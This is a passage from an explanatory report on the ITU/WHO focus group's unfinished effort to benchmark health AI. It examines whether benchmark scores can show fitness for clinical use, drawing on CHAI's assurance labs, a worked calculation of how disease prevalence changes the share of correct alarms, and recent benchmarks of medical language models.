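By 2023 the group could encode cases and run a basic test on the OCI platform, but it had not reached what it called "minimal viable benchmarking", the first version with real products and results that a health service could use. ITU gives several reasons besides the technical ones. Companies had little interest in a leaderboard on which they might not come first. They also held much of the knowledge needed to design the test but could not credibly run it themselves, and FG-AI4H had no separate organization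 to act as arbiter.

### How the work ended

In the 2025 final report, ITU counts 36 completed deliverables and 24 topic groups but says the work is far from complete. ITU says two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, paid for much of the work, in particular the OCI platform and the attendance of members from poorer countries.

The symptom group's report discusses large language models over several pages and proposes writing future test cases in ordinary language, which would remove the need for a shared set of codes, but the group did not test any language model. The final report therefore slightly overstates the omission when it says that the focus group did not address these models at all. The reason it gives is that they became popular only shortly before the focus group closed.

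The platform's specification seems never to have been published. ITU's *AI for Health Evaluation Considerations* (2021), a draft from January 2021, lists it as the planned DEL7.5, with editors from Bayer, MLLab and Fraunhofer HHI. The list of published deliverables in ITU's *FG-AI4H* omits both DEL7.5 and DEL7.3, the collection of test methods that the trial auditors had used. It includes topic description documents from 15 of the 24 topic groups.

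No public benchmark score for a named commercial product was found in the symptom group's report or ITU's summary of the results, though another topic group may have published one. The closest match is the audit of a company's retinopathy model, but the auditors' description does not name the company.

Three UN agencies, the ITU, WHO and World Intellectual Property Organization, agreed to launch a successor to the focus group, the Global Initiative on AI for Health. According to ITU, the initiative is meant to enable and promote the use of AI in health, building on the focus group's framework and community. The symptom group hoped to finish its benchmark under the initiative, which would recruit the doctors, run the test and publish the results. It is unclear whether the initiative has run any benchmark since then.

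## Whether a benchmark score shows that a health AI is fit for use

Suppose FG-AI4H had finished its platform and a retinopathy model had scored well on it. A hospital could rely on the score only if four premises held:

1. Organizers can gather test cases that resemble the patients the model will see.
2. Developers will submit the products they sell.
3. A good score carries over to a real clinic.
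4. Regulators or buyers will act on the scores.

Critics of medical benchmarks mostly dispute the third premise, usually without FG-AI4H in mind. The second and fourth have caused at least as much trouble in practice. Many of the objections specific to FG-AI4H come from its own evaluation document, DEL07.

### Finding the test cases

ITU acknowledges in DEL07 that good test data from several sources are scarce, and that a test usually covers only a very small part of all possible cases. For example, a retinopathy benchmark covering every combination of two sexes, six age bands, four grades of disease, five makes of camera and ten countries would have 2,400 combinations, and would need 240,000 photographs to include 100 of each. The London test had five times as many photographs, but they all came from one part of London. DEL07 proposes a sampling plan that sets how many patients of each kind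 the test needs, so that organizers search for the missing ones instead of taking whatever hospitals offer.

A sampling plan can include only the sources of variation that its designers know about. If they don't suspect that a software update changes a camera's colours, they won't collect photographs from before and after it. ITU addresses these "unknown unknowns" with a cycle in which clinics monitor the models they use and organizers add the failures to later tests. This should improve the test over time, but the first patients are exposed to the failures that reveal its gaps.

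The choice of cases also affects what developers build. Panch, Pollard and colleagues (2020) argue in *Yes, but will it work for my patients?* that benchmark datasets determine which problems algorithms solve first and for whom they work. Their criticism is of medical benchmarks in general, but it also applies to a hidden test, because developers know the test's task and scoring rule.

Even with good cases, experts may disagree about the right answers. ITU says in DEL07 that medicine always has conflicting "schools of thought" and that somebody must decide who appoints the experts, but does not say who. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, found that published comparisons of symptom checkers combined doctors' opinions in different ways. Some took the majority view, some took the most cautious one, and some had the doctors discuss each case until they agreed.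 If two doctors would send a patient to a GP within three weeks and a third would send him to hospital today, an app that recommends the GP is right when the majority view is used but dangerously wrong when the most cautious view is used.

Painter and colleagues suggest accepting a range of answers. In their example, the reference answer for a patient with ear pain is to see a GP within three weeks, and the app recommends a pharmacist within one week. The app's advice doesn't match but may well be safe. They also prefer cases based on patients' own descriptions, since doctors tend to write textbook ones. England's Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services, had already called for a national set of real patient histories that suppliers would not see. That is close to what FG-AI4H wanted. The objections to the first premise seem to be mostly about cost and care.

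### Getting developers to submit

Entrants in a machine-learning contest usually build a model for the contest, whereas a commercial product already exists and may do a slightly different job from the one being tested. ITU admits in DEL07 that such a product may also be hard to package. A symptom checker, for example, might consist of an app, a medical database and programs on several servers. Validation via interface avoids the packaging problem, and encrypted hardware can protect trade secrets, but neither gives a company a reason to risk a bad score on a product it already sells.

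The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, ran into this problem. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" that would test health AI before hospitals bought it. The first certified provider opened in 2025. BeeKeeperAI ran the software, and the medical schools of Mount Sinai and Morehouse supplied patient data for testing models of chronic heart failure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the provider had no models under test or in the pipeline at its launch. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive said that many startups were not ready, and that another validation "could create waves" for those beginning to sell a product.

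A provider of this kind can check how a model performs on records from hospitals other than the developer's own. CHAI says that the data stay with the hospital and that BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of the data or the model. But the provider cannot tell another hospital how the model will perform on that hospital's patients.

The developer also has more control than under FG-AI4H's plan, in which a topic group would define the task and the data. Under the *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025), the developer specifies the data it needs, and the organization supplying the data attests that they meet the specification. The developer also approves the parameters for the performance report and decides whether to publish the results. The handbook does require providers to disclose conflicts of interest and use CHAI's metrics in validation reports, and it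 forbids payments tied to a particular result. However, a developer could still request data from patients much like those in its training data, or keep a bad result private.

By the time the first provider opened, CHAI had given up on the larger plan. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, published in February 2026, reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, now considers the labs a misstep. He said that CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring afterwards. CHAI turned to helping hospitals manage their AI and rebranded the provider programme that month. One participating company said that CHAI had asked providers to stop calling themselves certified. The American Heart Association is working on a similar but smaller lab for models that predict cardiovascular disease.

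### From a score to a clinic

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that these stay the same everywhere. Let p be the share of people who are ill. The share of positive results that are right is then

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

For 1,000 people, this gives:

| | Half are ill | One in 100 is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 10 |
| Ill people the model flags | 450 | 9 |
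| Healthy people the model flags | 50 | 99 |
| Positive results that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 9 of 108 (about 8%) |

The model classifies 90% of all people correctly in both columns. But in the second clinic, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for even half of the alarms there to be correct.

Organizers still have a good reason to include many ill people, because a larger number makes the measured sensitivity more precise. Its standard error is about 9.5 percentage points with only 10 ill people and about 1.3 with 500. As long as the benchmark reports sensitivity and specificity separately, a clinic can put its own value of p into the formula. ITU expects each topic group to address whether its samples are balanced to represent the real world.

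The formula does not help if sensitivity and specificity change as well. Patients at a specialist hospital, for example, may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, argue that evaluation should start with the patients and the task for which a hospital will use the model. Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, an American maker of hospital records software. In an outside test, the model had an AUC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. This is good evidence against trusting a developer's figures but weaker evidence against FG-AI4H, since an independent test on several hospitals' data might have exposed the same problem.

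Their evidence on change over time is more of a problem for a fixed test. One study followed four models over 2.5 years and 1.83 million records and found that performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year. Another used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate how a model's influence on care makes its predictions less accurate. For example, if doctors treat a patient because of a warning and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a mistake. Test cases from before the model's introduction cannot show this effect.

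Local testing is also difficult. Bielick and colleagues report that of 2,425 American hospitals that used predictive models, 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did so less often. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which 93% of health systems used AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the United States was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a few models.

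Small hospitals also see few patients. If a clinic sees 300 people a year and one in 100 has the disease, it will have about three ill patients a year on whom to measure sensitivity. Bielick and colleagues accept that local validation may be impossible for rare conditions and suggest that similar hospitals pool their validation data through a federated network. This is close to FG-AI4H's federated benchmarking, provided that each hospital sees its own results as well as the average.

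Accuracy on local patients still does not show that a model helps them. In an evaluation of NHS Pathways, an algorithm for urgent care advice in Britain, Painter and colleagues report that 30% of the people it directed to an emergency department did not go. Another 10.8% went despite its advice to stay away. In DEL07, ITU gives the different example of an insurer that pays only when doctors follow the AI's recommendation. Doctors may then stop questioning the AI, even though its makers intended it only as an aid.

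FG-AI4H says its benchmark comes before clinical trials and does not replace them. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), known as DEL7.4, divides evaluation into four phases. Evaluators first examine the model's purpose and risks. They then test it on existing data, which includes benchmarking it against current care and, where relevant, other AI systems. The third phase is a clinical study with a suitable comparison and an outcome that matters, and in the fourth the hospital monitors the model in use. A benchmark is much cheaper than a trial and puts no patients at risk, so it makes sense to reject weak models in the second phase.

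Under the four-phase scheme, a good score would only justify a trial. This is a good answer to critics who think the group wanted to replace trials, but it gives the score less weight than the 2018 proposal, which had envisaged a score at which a model could operate on its own.

### Who would act on the scores

FG-AI4H's reports are not binding, so nobody has to take the test, publish the result or refuse to buy an untested product. In 2022, according to Painter and colleagues, the law in Britain and the European Union also let developers certify most symptom checkers themselves as low-risk devices, without an outside assessment.

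A voluntary test can still matter if regulators adopt it. For *Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care*, Morley, Murphy and colleagues interviewed policymakers from ten countries and territories and held a focus group with international health and technology experts. Participants said that regulators lacked the skills to assess AI, and they wanted ways other than randomized trials to show that a product works. They also discussed the lack of a mechanism for comparing similar algorithms, which is the purpose of a benchmark. Morley and colleagues thought that FG-AI4H could become a hub for international coordination. The interviews show that some officials wanted this kind of help, but not that any regulator would have relied on FG-AI4H's scores.

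The American government later rejected CHAI. Jim O'Neill, a deputy health secretary, said that CHAI had no regulatory authority and that "They don't speak for us", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He also called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join. CHAI's lab plan had already collapsed by then, but the dispute shows a difficulty for any private testing body. It needs official backing for its results to count, but that backing makes it look like an unaccountable regulator. FG-AI4H had the advantage of belonging to two UN agencies, although companies with products to sell helped design its tests.

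American efforts have since taken other approaches. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, launched an AI certification for healthcare organizations, not for AI products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)*. States are also setting up sandboxes for testing health AI while federal regulation stalls. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work.

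Painter and colleagues raise only one worry about FG-AI4H by name, which is its speed. They write that its process must keep pace with digital products and must not become a barrier to innovation. The symptom group tested no real products in about five years, which suggests that they were right to worry. However, most of that time went into preparing the test, and a finished benchmark is quick to repeat. Painter and colleagues expect tests on written cases to remain important, because developers update symptom checkers too often to run a new clinical trial each time.

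### Conversations and frequent updates

FG-AI4H designed its test mainly for models that take a set of data and return an answer. A language model that talks to a patient is harder to test this way, because its questions affect what the patient says next. One solution is to fix the conversation up to a certain point and score only the next message. HealthBench Professional does this with 525 cases, each scored against criteria that doctors wrote for it. This method cannot test whether the model would have asked the right questions earlier in the conversation. An organizer could instead have a person or a second model play the patient from a hidden case file, but the score would then depend partly on how well they played the role.

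The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, screened 388 candidate medical benchmarks, only 79 of which involved several rounds of interaction. It shortlisted eight and ran the same eight models on each. Scores on three were by then too close to the maximum to distinguish the models well, and scores on a fourth, the original HealthBench, differed too little between models. The collaboration kept four public benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, and added a private one of 312 diagnostic cases.

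The private benchmark protects its test cases less than FG-AI4H's closed environment would. The collaboration adapted the cases from case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which some models may have been trained on. It also sent the cases to the models through online interfaces, so a model's owner could in principle store them, as with validation via interface.

The combined results for 22 models ranged from 17.5 to 49.1 out of 100. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 48.9. The overall ranking obscures large differences in specific areas. GPT-6 Luna was eighth in reasoning but twentieth in carrying out tasks. On the safety and ethics questions in HealthBench Professional, scores among the top ten models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Of the 338 tasks whose location the collaboration could identify, 318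 were set in the United States.

Hidden cases are probably more useful for language models than for retinopathy models, because language models learn from public text that may include the answers to public tests. But hiding cases doesn't address every weakness. Bielick and colleagues cite a stress test in which leading models gave correct answers even after the testers removed critical information, yet failed after small changes in wording. Organizers could include such altered cases in a hidden test, much as the trial auditors altered photographs.

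A score applies only to the version tested, so frequent updates are a reason to repeat the test, as DEL07 proposes. For language models, the organizers would also have to replace cases that had become too easy, and a hospital would still have to check the model in its own setting. The InclusionMed Collaboration says its own rankings don't remove the need for that local check. The rankings can help a team decide which models to try, but they are less useful for choosing a chatbot for patients, because none of the five benchmarks focuses on patients or the public.
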